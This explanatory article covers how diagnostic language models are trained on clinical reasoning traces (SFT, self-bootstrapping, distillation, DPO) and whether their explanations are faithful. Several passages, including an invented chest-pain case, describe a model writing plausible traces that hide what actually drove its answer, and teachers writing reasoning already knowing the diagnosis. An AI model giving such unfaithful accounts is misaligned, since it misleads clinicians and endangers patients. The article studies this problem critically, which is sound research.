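# Interpretability and safety of language models trained on clinical reasoning for diagnosis

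## Diagnostic language models and what "interpretable" means

A diagnostic language model is a large language model (a program that learns statistical patterns from large collections of text) that produces a diagnosis from a written description of a patient. Some developers train such models further on the written reasoning of expert physicians and then adjust them to clinicians' preferences, so that each diagnosis comes with an account of how the model reached it. They often describe the result as "interpretable". General-purpose models already match or exceed physicians on some text-based diagnostic tasks (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026, *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*). But even a very accurate model is sometimes wrong, so the clinician has to decide whether to act on its answer. The written account should help with that decision. Whether it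 does depends partly on what "interpretable" means, a word people use for at least three different properties.

### How a physician and a language model reach a diagnosis

The National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015) describes diagnosis as a cycle. A clinician gathers findings by taking a history, examining the patient, ordering tests and consulting colleagues. The clinician then forms a *differential diagnosis*, a ranked list of the conditions that could explain the findings, and tests each one by checking for other signs the patient should have if that diagnosis were correct. The results make some conditions more likely and others less likely, which narrows the list. Before settling on the leading diagnosis, the clinician checks that it accounts for all the signs and symptoms. Complete certainty is out of reach, so the clinician aims for enough certainty to choose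 a treatment. *Transforming clinical reasoning* points out that clinicians seldom calculate probabilities, although their reasoning follows the logic of probability.

Physicians make many diagnoses quickly, by recognising a pattern. They may recognise Lyme disease at once from its bull's-eye rash, for example, and experts rely on pattern recognition more than novices do. *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* reviews early studies in which physicians thought aloud. These studies found that medical students formed and tested hypotheses in the same way as experienced doctors, but that the experienced doctors had better hypotheses. Both points complicate teaching a model from experts' written reasoning, because the written steps may be reconstructed after an immediate judgement and may leave out what made that judgement good.

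A language model usually works from findings that someone else has gathered. According to *Large language models for disease diagnosis* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), it receives them as text, typically a clinical note or a case report. The model splits the text into tokens (words or fragments of words). It then computes a probability for every possible next token, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats these steps. If the user asks only for a diagnosis, the first few tokens it generates are the answer.

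A *chain of thought* is a series of reasoning steps that a model writes before or with its answer. A user can ask for one, or a developer can train the model to write one by default. In *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability* (2024), Savage, Nayak and colleagues instructed GPT-4 (released in 2023) to build a differential diagnosis before it answered, and gave it two worked cases to imitate. In one case, a man had chest pain two months after a heart attack. The rationale listed six possible causes, then used a scratching heart sound and the electrical tracing of the heart to arrive at Dressler syndrome, an inflammation around the heart.

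Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so the written steps can influence the diagnosis. Given a case *x*, the model first draws a reasoning trace *r* from P(*r* | *x*) and then a diagnosis *y* from P(*y* | *x*, *r*). The second probability does not have to vary with *r*, so a trace can contain sound medical reasoning and still have no effect on the diagnosis.

Training on experts' reasoning changes which traces the model tends to write. *Critique of impure reason* (Sim and Chen, 2025) describes supervised fine-tuning, in which developers show the model example inputs paired with the outputs they want. Here the input is a case and the output is an expert's written reasoning towards the diagnosis. Preference training then favours the outputs that human judges prefer. Both methods act on the text without inspecting the computation that produced the diagnosis. In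 *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warned about a related design, in which a separate component learns from human explanations to explain a model's decisions. They observed that such training makes explanations convincing but does not guarantee that they describe the model accurately. When a diagnostic model writes its trace before its answer, the two are more closely linked, but the training target has the same limitation.

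### One case, with and without a reasoning trace

In an invented case, a 61-year-old woman comes to an emergency department at night with an hour of burning pain behind the breastbone, which began after a heavy meal. She is sweating and nauseated. She has diabetes and takes an antacid for acid reflux. Her first electrocardiogram (ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity) is normal, and the nurse who received her has typed "reflux?" in the notes. But she is having a heart attack, which a later blood test will reveal. The National Academies mention that a clinician may make this mistake, settling on acid reflux because it is common even though the patient is having a heart attack with similar symptoms.

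| Bare diagnosis | Diagnosis with a reasoning trace |
|---|---|
| Acid reflux. | The pain is burning, lies behind the breastbone and began after a heavy meal. The patient already takes an antacid for reflux. A heart attack or a clot in the lung could also cause chest pain, but the normal ECG makes a heart attack less likely. Most likely diagnosis: acid reflux. |

The clinician can only accept the bare answer or start again, but the longer answer gives them something to check. A careful reader may notice that it omits the sweating and the diabetes, and that it relies heavily on a single early ECG, which can be normal during a heart attack. A hurried reader may miss these problems because the paragraph seems sensible.

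### Plausible, faithful, or useful for catching errors

*Plausibility* is how convincing and medically sound a trace seems to a clinician. *Faithfulness* is how accurately the trace describes what produced the model's answer. Jacovi and Goldberg drew this distinction for explanations of language systems generally, and argued that faithfulness comes in degrees because every explanation simplifies. The third property is whether a trace helps its reader tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones. In the chest pain case, a trace could have any one of these properties without the other two.

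Suppose the model's answer depended on the nurse's "reflux?", so that deleting that one word from the record changes the answer to "heart attack". Suppose the trace doesn't mention the note, and explains the findings that don't fit reflux by adding that pain of any kind can cause sweating and nausea. A clinician would find this trace plausible, but it misdescribes the source of the answer and gives the clinician no reason to doubt it.

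Suppose instead that the model writes: "The record contains an antacid, a night-time arrival and the word 'reflux', and records like this usually end in a diagnosis of reflux." This may accurately describe the computation, but no clinician would accept the hour of arrival as a medical reason. If the model gives similar reasons for its correct answers, the trace does not help the reader pick out the incorrect ones. The reader might learn to distrust the model in general without knowing which answers to doubt.

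Finally, the trace might include the sentence "The ECG shows a heart attack" and still end with a diagnosis of reflux. The ECG is normal, and the false sentence has no effect on the answer, which again comes from the nurse's note. The trace is neither plausible nor faithful. But the clinician notices the contradiction, orders the blood test and finds the heart attack. Jacovi and Goldberg constructed an extreme example, a fictional system that highlights random content words when it is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People using it would make better decisions without learning anything true about how it works.

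Faithfulness is the hardest of the three to define. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides it into four requirements. The steps must be causally relevant. If the model would still answer "reflux" after someone changed "normal ECG" to "abnormal ECG" in the trace, that step did not affect the answer. The conclusion must depend on the reasoning and not on some unstated motive. The account must include every important cause, such as the nurse's note, but need not describe every internal operation. The reasoning should also be sound, although the paper applies this requirement less strictly because a model can reason badly and report its reasoning accurately.

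### Automation bias, calibration and the persuasive trace

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* repeats a standard division into errors of commission, where the user follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, where the user fails to act because the system didn't prompt them. A doctor who sends the woman home with an antacid because the model suggested reflux makes an error of commission. A doctor who would normally have ordered the blood test but skips it because the model gave no warning makes an error of omission. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* notes that highly accurate automation increases the bias, making users less able to detect the remaining failures.

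*Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches actual accuracy. When a well-calibrated model assigns 80% confidence to each of 100 diagnoses, about 80 of them are correct. Clinicians also calibrate themselves, by learning how their patients' cases turned out. Trust in a system can be calibrated too, and *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating clinical decision support, assesses whether a clinician's confidence in a system matches its reliability. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians reported more confidence when a decision support system was active (a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance), but their confidence did not track whether the system was right.

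A persuasive trace can improve or worsen this match, depending on whether traces behind wrong answers look worse than traces behind right ones. Savage and colleagues examined 100 of GPT-4's rationales and found false logic in 65% of those that accompanied wrong answers, compared with 18% of those that accompanied right ones. With the differential diagnosis prompt, GPT-4 answered 78% of the study's licensing-exam questions correctly. If those rates held across all the questions, an answer with a flawed rationale would be wrong about half the time, and an answer with a clean one about 11% of the time, compared with 22% for answers overall. Checking a rationale for flaws therefore helps a reader judge the answer, but a clean rationale doesn't prove that the answer is right.

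Training on expert prose could shrink that gain. A model trained to write like a specialist may write just as well when it is wrong. If flaws appeared in 18% of rationales whether the answer was right or wrong, checking for them would not help identify wrong answers. Savage and colleagues caution against extending their findings to models fine-tuned on clinical reasoning.

Checking also takes effort. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, contrasts a mark on a scan, which a clinician can verify by looking at the marked spot, with an open-ended diagnosis, which takes much the same reasoning to verify as to make independently. Sánchez offers this as a hypothesis about why accurate models may not help physicians much. If it is right, clinicians will often scrutinize a trace least on a busy shift, when a second look would be most valuable.

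### The arguments for and against relying on traces

Developers and clinicians who favour reasoning traces are responding to the "black box" problem, that a doctor cannot challenge the reasoning behind an unexplained answer. *Medical reasoning in LLMs* (Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar, 2025) presents written reasoning as a solution because a reader can follow it and see which mistaken belief or missing fact led to a wrong diagnosis. Sim and Chen expect it to help clinicians resolve disagreements between the model's suggestion and their own. Savage and colleagues stress that physicians already know how to criticise a differential diagnosis, so they can check one written by a model for factual and logical errors. The researchers concede, however, that a sound rationale does not guarantee a correct answer.

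Sceptics reply that a model may write its explanation after it has reached its answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, a 2026 study of clinical decision support, raises the concern that a model may answer correctly while citing concepts that do not govern its answer. Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought can capture only some of the routes that led to an answer, because it is a single sequence of sentences and the model processes many relationships in parallel. Savage and colleagues' results leave room for this reading. GPT-4's accuracy stayed between 72% and 78% whichever style of clinical reasoning the prompt requested, and one of the three explanations they propose is that the model fitted its account to the requested format afterwards. Another is that GPT-4 had already got as much as it could from the written cases, so the result does not settle the question.

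Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from April 2024 to June 2025, with extra manual checks for medicine. In 14 of the 35 medical papers, a central claim relied on the chain of thought being a true account of the model's computation. The sample is small, but it suggests that this assumption is common in medical papers on chain of thought.

Defenders reasonably reply that a doctor can check a textbook explanation against the patient whether or not the model used it, and that on hard problems the model may need its written steps to reach the answer. For a single patient, then, faithfulness may matter less than whether a doctor can find the mistake in the trace. Faithfulness matters most to people who have to predict where a model will fail next, because checking each stated step can miss an unstated cause. In the first version of the chest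 pain case, every finding in the trace was true. If the nurse's note drives the model's answer, the same error will recur whenever a triage note is wrong, and hospital staff who read only the traces will not see the pattern.

Barez and colleagues defend holding models to a higher standard than physicians, who also rationalise. They argue that human experts in critical fields are held accountable through licensing and documentary evidence, while readers often accept a model's chain of thought without comparable cross-examination.

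### Which studies bear on which property

Benchmark tests count correct diagnoses and show how many errors, and what kinds, a clinician would have to catch. They do not directly measure any of the three properties.

Clinicians' ratings of written reasoning measure plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that such ratings cannot measure faithfulness, because a rater who could already see how the model worked would not need the explanation. Detailed scoring guides have the same limit. Jiang and colleagues treat them as measures of *expressed* reasoning, meaning what appears in the response. Questionnaires that ask clinicians whether they understood the model measure a feeling of understanding. *MDEF-AI* separates this feeling from actual transparency.

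To test whether a reasoning trace is faithful, researchers must alter the trace or the case and observe whether the diagnosis changes. The evidence is still indirect, since *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that different tests rest on different assumptions and can disagree. A changed diagnosis shows that the edit mattered, but it doesn't establish that the original trace was accurate.

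Only studies with clinicians can show whether traces help people catch errors. Randomised trials compare physicians with and without a model, but they mostly test the model's advice as a whole. To isolate the effect of the trace, an experiment has to hold the advice constant while varying the explanation, and include wrong advice so that there are errors to catch. Observation in clinics can then establish whether clinicians read the traces at all when patients are waiting.

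## Fine-tuning on diagnostic reasoning: where the traces come from and how they are learned

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to predict each successive word of an example diagnostic reasoning trace and its diagnosis. For each case, training adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, to make those words more probable. The procedure is the same whether the trace comes from a physician, a published report or another model.

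### What the objective rewards

For one example, SFT maximises this sum:

log P(*r*, *y* | *x*; θ) = Σₜ log P(*w*ₜ | *x*, *w*₁, …, *w*ₜ₋₁; θ)

As before, *x* is the case, *r* the trace and *y* the diagnosis. The tokens of the trace, followed by those of the diagnosis, are *w*₁, *w*₂, …, *t* is a token's position, and θ is the model's parameters. Each term is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the example's next token, given the case and all the tokens before it, and Σ adds these terms. A probability never exceeds 1, so each logarithm is zero or negative, and the best possible total is zero. *Generative Reward Models* (2024) gives the same objective as a loss, a quantity to minimise, averaged over a dataset of questions, rationales and answers.

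Suppose the example for the woman with chest pain has the trace "Sweating suggests infarction" and the diagnosis "infarction" (a heart attack). The probabilities below are invented, and each word counts as one token.

| Next word in the example | Model's probability | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Sweating | 0.05 | −3.00 |
| suggests | 0.20 | −1.61 |
| infarction | 0.10 | −2.30 |
| Diagnosis: | 0.90 | −0.11 |
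| infarction | 0.80 | −0.22 |

The total is −7.24, of which the diagnosis accounts for only −0.22. Doubling the probability of "suggests" would raise the total by 0.69, while making the model certain of the diagnosis would raise it by only 0.22. "Indicates" would serve the argument just as well as "suggests", but any probability the model gives to "indicates" is unavailable for "suggests", so the loss measures resemblance to the text.

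The training loss does not measure whether the trace caused the diagnosis. The model might give "infarction" a probability of 0.80 because the trace has just named it, because the case mentions sweating, or because of some irrelevant detail in the record, and the loss would be the same for all three reasons. Training may still encourage the model to rely on its trace, since copying the trace's conclusion is an easy way to predict the diagnosis.

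The evidence is mixed on whether the reasoning in the traces matters. Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, cite work by Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) in which training on rationales improved accuracy even after the researchers shuffled the rationales or cut them to a few key tokens, so the gain evidently did not depend on coherent argument. But in their own medical experiment, Jiang, Peng and colleagues found that training on traces lowered the probability a model gave its eventual answer before writing any reasoning, from 0.75 to 0.64. The trained model was therefore less committed to an answer at the outset.

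### Five sources of reasoning traces

| Source | Expert effort | Scale | Likely faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians write the traces | Very high | Hundreds | Hindsight, and missing intuitive steps |
| A model extracts reasons from published case reports | Moderate, if experts check samples | Thousands | Hindsight, unusual cases, errors in extraction |
| The model generates traces from a few examples and a filter keeps those with the known diagnosis (self-bootstrapping) | Low | Limited by the number of diagnosed cases | Wrong steps that end in the right diagnosis |
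| A stronger model writes the traces (distillation) | Low | Hundreds of thousands | The teacher's errors, and imitation of its style without its knowledge |
| Software builds cases or traces from a disease knowledge base | Low once the base exists | Many per disease | Artificial presentations, and gaps where the base has no entry |

Expert time is the scarce resource. For *MedPRMBench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that check medical reasoning step by step, 86 physicians from top-tier Chinese hospitals validated 14,982 candidate items, and almost every annotation was checked by a different physician. These physicians were reviewing reasoning, and writing it probably takes longer.

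A trace written by a person may not show how anyone reached the diagnosis. *Med-CoReasoner* (2026) points out that the rationales in MMedBench, a multilingual set of medical questions, were written by people who already knew the correct answer. The project generated new traces that reason forward from the question, and judged them by whether training on them improved a model's performance. The experiments with shuffled rationales weaken that test, since a model can improve without learning from the order of the argument.

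Case reports offer clinicians' own reasons at lower cost. In *MedCaseReasoning* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a language model extracted these reasons, and the model being trained joined them into prose. Physicians reviewed 100 cases and found the steps faithful to the report and clinically relevant in 93%. But clinicians who write case reports also know the outcome, and they usually choose rare or complex diseases.

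Distillation produces far more text. *ReasonMed* (2025) keeps 370,000 examples from 1.7 million reasoning paths that several models generated. The information given to the teacher matters as much as the quantity of text. In *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), the teacher receives the patient's history and tissue findings without the answer and attempts each case several times. Another model then keeps the attempts that include the true diagnosis. The researchers also withheld the original list of candidate diseases, arguing that different pathologists might reasonably suspect different diseases and that a teacher with the list might refer to it directly.

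*Training LLMs for EHR-Based Reasoning Tasks via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by contrast, uses a prompt that gives the teacher model the true outcome and instructs it to write reasoning that leads to that outcome, without mentioning it during the reasoning. The finished trace reads like a prediction from the patient's record, although the teacher was given the answer beforehand.

*MedReason* (2025) bases the steps of its traces on a knowledge graph, a database of linked medical facts, and reports that training on these traces improved several models on medical question sets. But clinical reasoning takes more than correct facts. Clinicians also choose which alternative diagnoses to discuss, and a list of true relations does not determine that choice. When Wu and colleagues compared models' traces with the reasons in case reports, the model trained on MedReason's data mentioned 41% of the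 clinicians' reasons, while the general model it was built on mentioned 45%. Further training on case reports raised the figure to 52%.

### MedFound and self-bootstrapping

Wang, Liu and colleagues introduced MedFound, a model with 176 billion parameters, in *A generalist medical language model for disease diagnosis assistance* (2025). They first pretrained it on medical text and real clinical records. Like fine-tuning, pretraining trains a model to predict the next word, but on ordinary documents instead of worked cases. A model can learn medical vocabulary and associations between findings and diseases from these documents without learning a consistent way to set out a diagnosis.

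The developers then fine-tuned MedFound on chains of thought, using self-bootstrapping to teach it how physicians infer a diagnosis. After that, they applied preference alignment. Their ablation studies, which test a system with parts of its training removed, supported the value of the main components. The weights are public, but the model card for medicalai's *MedFound-176B* restricts the model to research and bars clinical use.

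Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) described an influential version of self-bootstrapping in *STaR*. They gave a model a few worked examples (ten for a set of commonsense questions) and asked it to reason through thousands of other questions with known answers. They kept the traces that reached the correct answer. When the model got a question wrong, they gave it the correct answer as a hint, asked for a trace that led to it, and removed the hint before training. They fine-tuned the original model on both groups of traces, used the fine-tuned model to generate a new set, and repeated the cycle until performance stopped improving.

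The method raised a six-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the commonsense questions to 72.5%, compared with 60.0% after training on answers alone. Without the hinted traces, accuracy was 68.8%. Self-bootstrapping methods differ between projects in the number of examples and the rule for keeping a trace.

With hints, the model learns to imitate traces sampled from P(*r* | *x*, *y*), where the trace *r* depends on the answer *y* as well as the case *x*, rather than from P(*r* | *x*). If the model is given the diagnosis of a heart attack, it can emphasize the woman's sweating and say little about her heavy meal. SFT then trains it to write this selective account from the case alone. This is useful when the model's first impression is right, but a model that has settled on reflux could be just as selective in favour of reflux.

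### RaDaR's synthetic patients

*A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes RaDaR, a model that combines distillation with a knowledge base. Its developers started from a 32-billion-parameter model that others had distilled from DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. They trained this smaller model on 49,170 real cases from published reports and 104,666 synthetic ones.

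Each synthetic case began with a disease in Orphanet, a curated catalogue that records how often findings accompany each rare disease. The software chose up to three common findings as anchors and sampled others according to their frequency. To make the findings less tidy, it then replaced a few with vaguer terms, added some from similar diseases, and sometimes dropped up to half of a long list. GPT-4o turned the result into a case narrative without being given the disease's name, which reduced the risk of a textbook description. GPT-4o then received the name and corrected implausible details.

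DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning for both real and synthetic cases. The developers kept its first attempt if the true disease appeared among its five suggestions. Otherwise, they gave DeepSeek-R1 the diagnosis, asked it to reflect and write a complete new attempt, and kept the corrected version. This produced 153,836 traces, one per case, which they used for SFT before preference training.

Like STaR's hinted traces, the second attempts were written with the answer already known. On held-out cases that stopped before any decisive test, DeepSeek-R1, the teacher, listed the right disease only 35.52% of the time. It probably did better on the training cases, because the held-out set gives extra weight to the rarest diseases, but second attempts could still make up a large share of the traces for real patients.

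Chen and colleagues tested the value of the synthetic cases on a smaller, 14-billion-parameter model. It reached 39.08% accuracy when trained on synthetic cases alone and 37.58% when trained on real reports alone. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the traces for both groups, so the experiment compares sources of cases and cannot show whether the model would have learned more from clinicians' reasoning. The synthetic collection is also more than twice as large, and it covers diseases more evenly, which is an advantage on a test set with no more than three cases per disease.

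The benefit was clearest for diseases with no real training cases, where adding synthetic cases to the real data raised accuracy by 7.31 percentage points. Accuracy kept rising as the number of synthetic cases per disease increased from 1 to 30, although the fitted curve implies that each doubling multiplied accuracy by only about 1.06. Nearly 2,000 rare diseases remain outside the training data because the knowledge bases do not describe their typical findings.

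### Clinicians' examples, guidelines and a teacher model

Clinicians were more directly involved in RareSeek-R1, another model for rare diseases. In *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) first trained a 70-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 on 149,341 documents, including 48,852 hospital records, to add knowledge of rare diseases. They then trained it on 17,477 traces to teach it diagnostic reasoning.

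Clinical experts wrote 500 of those traces from patients' records, noting the key findings, the candidate diseases and the evidence at each decision point. The team cites MedFound for this use of expert examples as seeds. DeepSeek-R1 generated another 20,000 traces using standard prompts and clinical guidelines. GPT-4o screened them for contradictions and medical errors, clinicians reviewed the doubtful ones, and 16,977 remained. This lets clinicians focus on the traces most likely to have problems, but an error that GPT-4o missed could enter the training set without any clinician seeing it.

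During training, the input *x* in the objective above contains the relevant guideline as well as the case, and the target contains the trace and the diagnosis. The guideline can supply sound diagnostic criteria, but the loss does not measure whether the trace applies them correctly. Yang and colleagues' formula for generating traces also includes the known diagnosis, which suggests that the teacher could see the diagnosis its reasoning had to reach.

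Both stages of training improved accuracy across the fine-tuned models. On hospital records from the same institutions as the training data, the average gain was 11.8% from the first stage and a further 9.5% from the reasoning stage. On a public benchmark that lists only patients' findings, the gains were 4.4% and 3.9%. The reasoning stage also trains the models on more diagnosed cases, so the traces may not account for all of its gains. Training on the same cases and diagnoses without traces would separate the two effects, as STaR's comparison did for commonsense questions.

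### Right diagnoses from wrong steps

STaR's filter is based on the assumption that traces with correct answers are better than traces with incorrect ones, which is reasonable on average. If the error rates that Savage and colleagues found in GPT-4's rationales held across all their questions, discarding every wrong answer would reduce the share of rationales with false logic from about 28% to 18%. SFT would still raise the probability of the words in the remaining flawed traces, just as it does for sound reasoning.

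Wrong steps survive because the filter checks only the final answer. A trace for the woman with chest pain could include the claim that her normal ECG confirms a heart attack and still pass if its final answer was "heart attack". A trace may also contain a false reason for ruling out a competing disease, or a mistake that a later step corrects, without affecting the answer. *Gazal-R1* (2025), a paper on training a medical reasoning model, calls this problem "false positive verification".

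How often flawed reasoning still reaches the right answer depends on the task. Zelikman and colleagues found that a mistake in written arithmetic was extremely likely to make the answer wrong, but on their five-option commonsense questions a guess is right about 20% of the time. When they made the model's attempts more random to collect more correct traces, they got more right answers with incorrect reasoning, and the trained models were worse. An open-ended diagnosis is much harder to guess than one of five options, which favours RaDaR's filter. Accepting any of five suggestions and revealing the diagnosis after a failure both weaken that advantage.

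A model can also make more factual errors in its reasoning steps than the traces it learned from. Jiang, Peng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small general model, on a stronger teacher's solutions to medical licensing questions. The student's accuracy, based on a majority vote over 64 attempts, rose from 74.7% to 84.4%, and its confidence became better calibrated. Another language model then judged each step separately for factual errors. The student's error rate rose from 30.6% before training to 50.3% afterwards, compared with 17.3% for the teacher. The rate also rose, from 22.1% to 37.5%, on the 784 questions that the student answered correctly both before and after training, so keeping only correct answers would not have removed the problem.

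The percentages depend on the judge, and another judging model found a rise from 9.7% to 17.3%. The evidence that errors increased is stronger, because a clinical expert who reviewed 150 steps without knowing their source also found a rise, from an estimated 27.4% before training to 40.7% after. Training on traces does not always do this much harm. A larger student model, with 32 billion parameters, deteriorated less, and Mistral-7B, a weaker starting model, improved in both accuracy and factual reliability.

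Jiang, Peng and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the split. Of the 159 questions that the student newly answered correctly by majority vote, 123 already had the right option as its second most frequent choice, so a small shift in probability was enough to correct the answer. But writing a sound rationale requires many separate medical facts, and a student can learn the teacher's manner of explanation without learning them all.

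This makes repeated distillation risky. If developers filter the student's traces by their answers and train another model on them, the new training data will include the false steps. Checking every step would help, but it would require the expert labour that the filter was meant to avoid.

### How much expert reasoning is left

Clinicians wrote about 3% of the traces in RareSeek-R1's reasoning stage and none of those in RaDaR's. Their influence on RareSeek-R1 is somewhat greater than that share suggests, because the 500 expert traces also served as patterns for the generated ones. Zelikman and colleagues found that keeping the original examples in the prompt made later traces much less likely to drift away from them. But generated traces most easily retain the form of expert reasoning, such as the order of the steps and the habit of ruling out alternatives, while their medical content comes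 mainly from the teacher model.

Experts also supply the case reports, confirmed diagnoses, guidelines and disease catalogues. These determine what the model reads and what conclusion it should reach, but leave the teacher considerable freedom over the steps in between.

Machine-written reasoning may still be good. The expert in the audit by Jiang, Peng and colleagues found errors in an estimated 2.4% of the teacher's steps, far fewer than in the student's. A strong model can also write out considerations that a physician would leave unstated. But a clinician who reads that a model learned from "expert reasoning" might assume that a specialist reasoned this way about a similar patient. RaDaR's SFT data instead contains DeepSeek-R1's accounts of published cases, which it may have written after seeing the diagnosis.

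## Preference alignment and reinforcement learning on diagnostic reasoning

Supervised fine-tuning only gives a model outputs to copy, so the model never learns which of its own attempts go wrong. Many developers therefore add a second stage, where they compare or score several outputs for the same case and train the model to favor the better ones.

One reason for a preference stage is that people often find it easier to judge which of two responses is better than to write an expert response themselves, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Chen and colleagues added this stage to RaDaR because the quality and coverage of traces from its teacher, DeepSeek-R1, still constrained the model after SFT.

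Imitation can also fail to carry over to new questions. *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang et al., 2026) tested this on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with a scoring guide for each. It gave GPT-5.1 the guides and clinicians' ideal answers for 3,000 questions, had it write three strong answers to each, and fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model on those answers. The model's score on the training questions rose from 41.3% to about 52% and then levelled off, while its score on the other 2,000 fluctuated without lasting improvement. The test covered only one small model and one training method. RareSeek-R1's gains on held-out records show that SFT can generalise when the task is to name a disease, but open-ended advice may be harder to learn by imitation.

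### The DPO loss

Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from pairs of outputs for the same case. Call the preferred output *o*⁺ and the rejected one *o*⁻, where each consists of a trace followed by a diagnosis. For one pair, the loss is:

L(θ) = −log σ( β [ log (P(*o*⁺ | *x*; θ) / P(*o*⁺ | *x*; ref)) − log (P(*o*⁻ | *x*; θ) / P(*o*⁻ | *x*; ref)) ] )

As before, *x* is the case and θ denotes the parameters of the model in training. The label "ref" marks a frozen reference model, normally the one that SFT produced. Each fraction is the ratio of the probabilities that the two models give to the same output, so its logarithm measures how far training has raised or lowered that output's probability. The developer chooses β, a positive number. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training averages the loss over all pairs and adjusts θ to reduce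 it.

Suppose β is 0.1, and training has raised the log-probability of the preferred output by 2 and lowered that of the rejected output by 3. The preferred output is now about 7 times as probable as under the reference model, and the rejected output is about a twentieth as probable.

| Quantity | Start of training | After these changes |
|---|---|---|
| Log ratio, preferred output | 0 | 2 |
| Log ratio, rejected output | 0 | −3 |
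| Margin (β × difference) | 0 | 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 |
| σ(margin) | 0.500 | 0.622 |
| Loss | 0.693 | 0.474 |

The value 0.622 is the model's implied probability that a judge would prefer *o*⁺. It comes from the Bradley–Terry model of choice, which assumes that each output has a hidden reward and that the probability of preferring one output to another is σ of the difference in their rewards. Earlier methods trained a separate model to estimate the rewards, then used reinforcement learning to increase them, with a penalty (weighted by β) for moving away from the reference model.

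Rafailov and colleagues showed that the ideal solution to that problem gives each output a probability proportional to P(*o* | *x*; ref) × exp(reward/β). Solving for the reward gives β times the log ratio, plus a term that depends only on the case. Both outputs in a pair share that term, so subtracting one reward from the other cancels it and leaves the DPO margin. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that DPO therefore still learns a reward, inside the language model.

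A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. With β at 0.5, the same changes would give a margin of 2.5 and a loss of only 0.079, so moving further would reduce the loss little. Each pair's influence also shrinks as the model learns to rank it correctly. In the example, its weight falls from 0.5 to 0.378.

The loss treats each output as a whole, adding the log-probability of the trace to that of the diagnosis given the trace. One label may therefore cover hundreds of words, so a false step in a preferred trace becomes more likely along with the rest, and a sound step in a rejected trace becomes less likely. The loss also depends only on the difference between the two log ratios. If the log ratio had fallen by 1 for the preferred output and by 6 for the rejected one, the margin would still be 0.5, even though the model had become less likely to write the preferred output.

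### How developers build the pairs

Chen and colleagues built RaDaR's preference pairs without asking anyone to compare traces. They sampled five cases per disease and had the fine-tuned model attempt each one four times. They then used the same automated check that had screened the SFT traces to label traces as preferred if they led to a correct diagnosis and rejected if they led to a wrong one. They kept no more than three pairs per disease because extra pairs had brought no significant gain in pilot experiments on smaller models.

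The result was 14,250 pairs from 4,750 cases, or exactly three per case. A case can supply a pair only if the model sometimes gets it right and sometimes wrong, so this stage concentrates on cases of borderline difficulty for the model. It does not directly improve diagnosis of diseases that the model never identifies.

Chen and colleagues describe the stage as favouring clinically accurate reasoning, but the check covered only the diagnosis. Training can therefore still reinforce wrong steps that lead to right answers, although the rejected traces reduce this problem somewhat. DPO does little to reinforce a false step that is equally common in preferred and rejected traces, because it raises the step's probability in one and lowers it in the other. These effects do not cancel out for false steps that tend to accompany correct diagnoses.

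MedFound's preference stage has a broader aim. *A generalist medical language model for disease diagnosis assistance* describes a "unified preference alignment framework" to align the model with standard clinical practice, which involves more than naming the right disease. Two outputs could both give heart attack as the diagnosis for the woman with chest pain, while only one recommends the blood test that her doctors would expect. RaDaR's check would accept both, but a preference for standard practice could separate them.

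Developers can also ask specialists to choose between paired responses, as in *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*, which used experts' preferences for DPO after SFT. The specialists' choices reflect clinical judgement that an automated check would miss, but each pair takes up a specialist's time.

### A model trained to explain without losing accuracy

Some models answer less accurately when they have to explain their answers. In *Stabilizing Reasoning in Medical LLMs with Continued Pretraining and Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Kawakami, Suzuki and Iwasawa (2025) tried to remove this loss of accuracy in a Japanese medical model with 72 billion parameters. They first continued its pretraining on Japanese medical text, then trained it on preferences drawn from licensing-exam questions up to 2017.

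For each question, the researchers ranked a verified explanation with the correct answer first, the model's own explanation with a correct answer second, and an explanation with a wrong answer last. Because the first two both reach the correct answer, the ranking rewards the text of the explanation as well as the result. The researchers assumed that the verified explanations contained better reasoning, but no experts compared the pairs.

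Kawakami and colleagues' method, reasoning preference optimization (RPO), adds the SFT loss on the preferred response to the DPO loss, with 10 times the weight. DPO alone allows the preferred trace to become less likely, and the SFT term discourages this. The table shows the share of available points each version earned on exams from 2018 to 2022.

| Training | Answer only | Explanation, then answer |
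|---|---|---|
| Base model (Qwen2.5-72B) | 0.802 | 0.710 |
| RPO alone | 0.838 | 0.807 |
| Medical pretraining alone | 0.867 | 0.834 |
| Medical pretraining, then DPO | 0.868 | 0.848 |
| Medical pretraining, then RPO | 0.868 | 0.868 |

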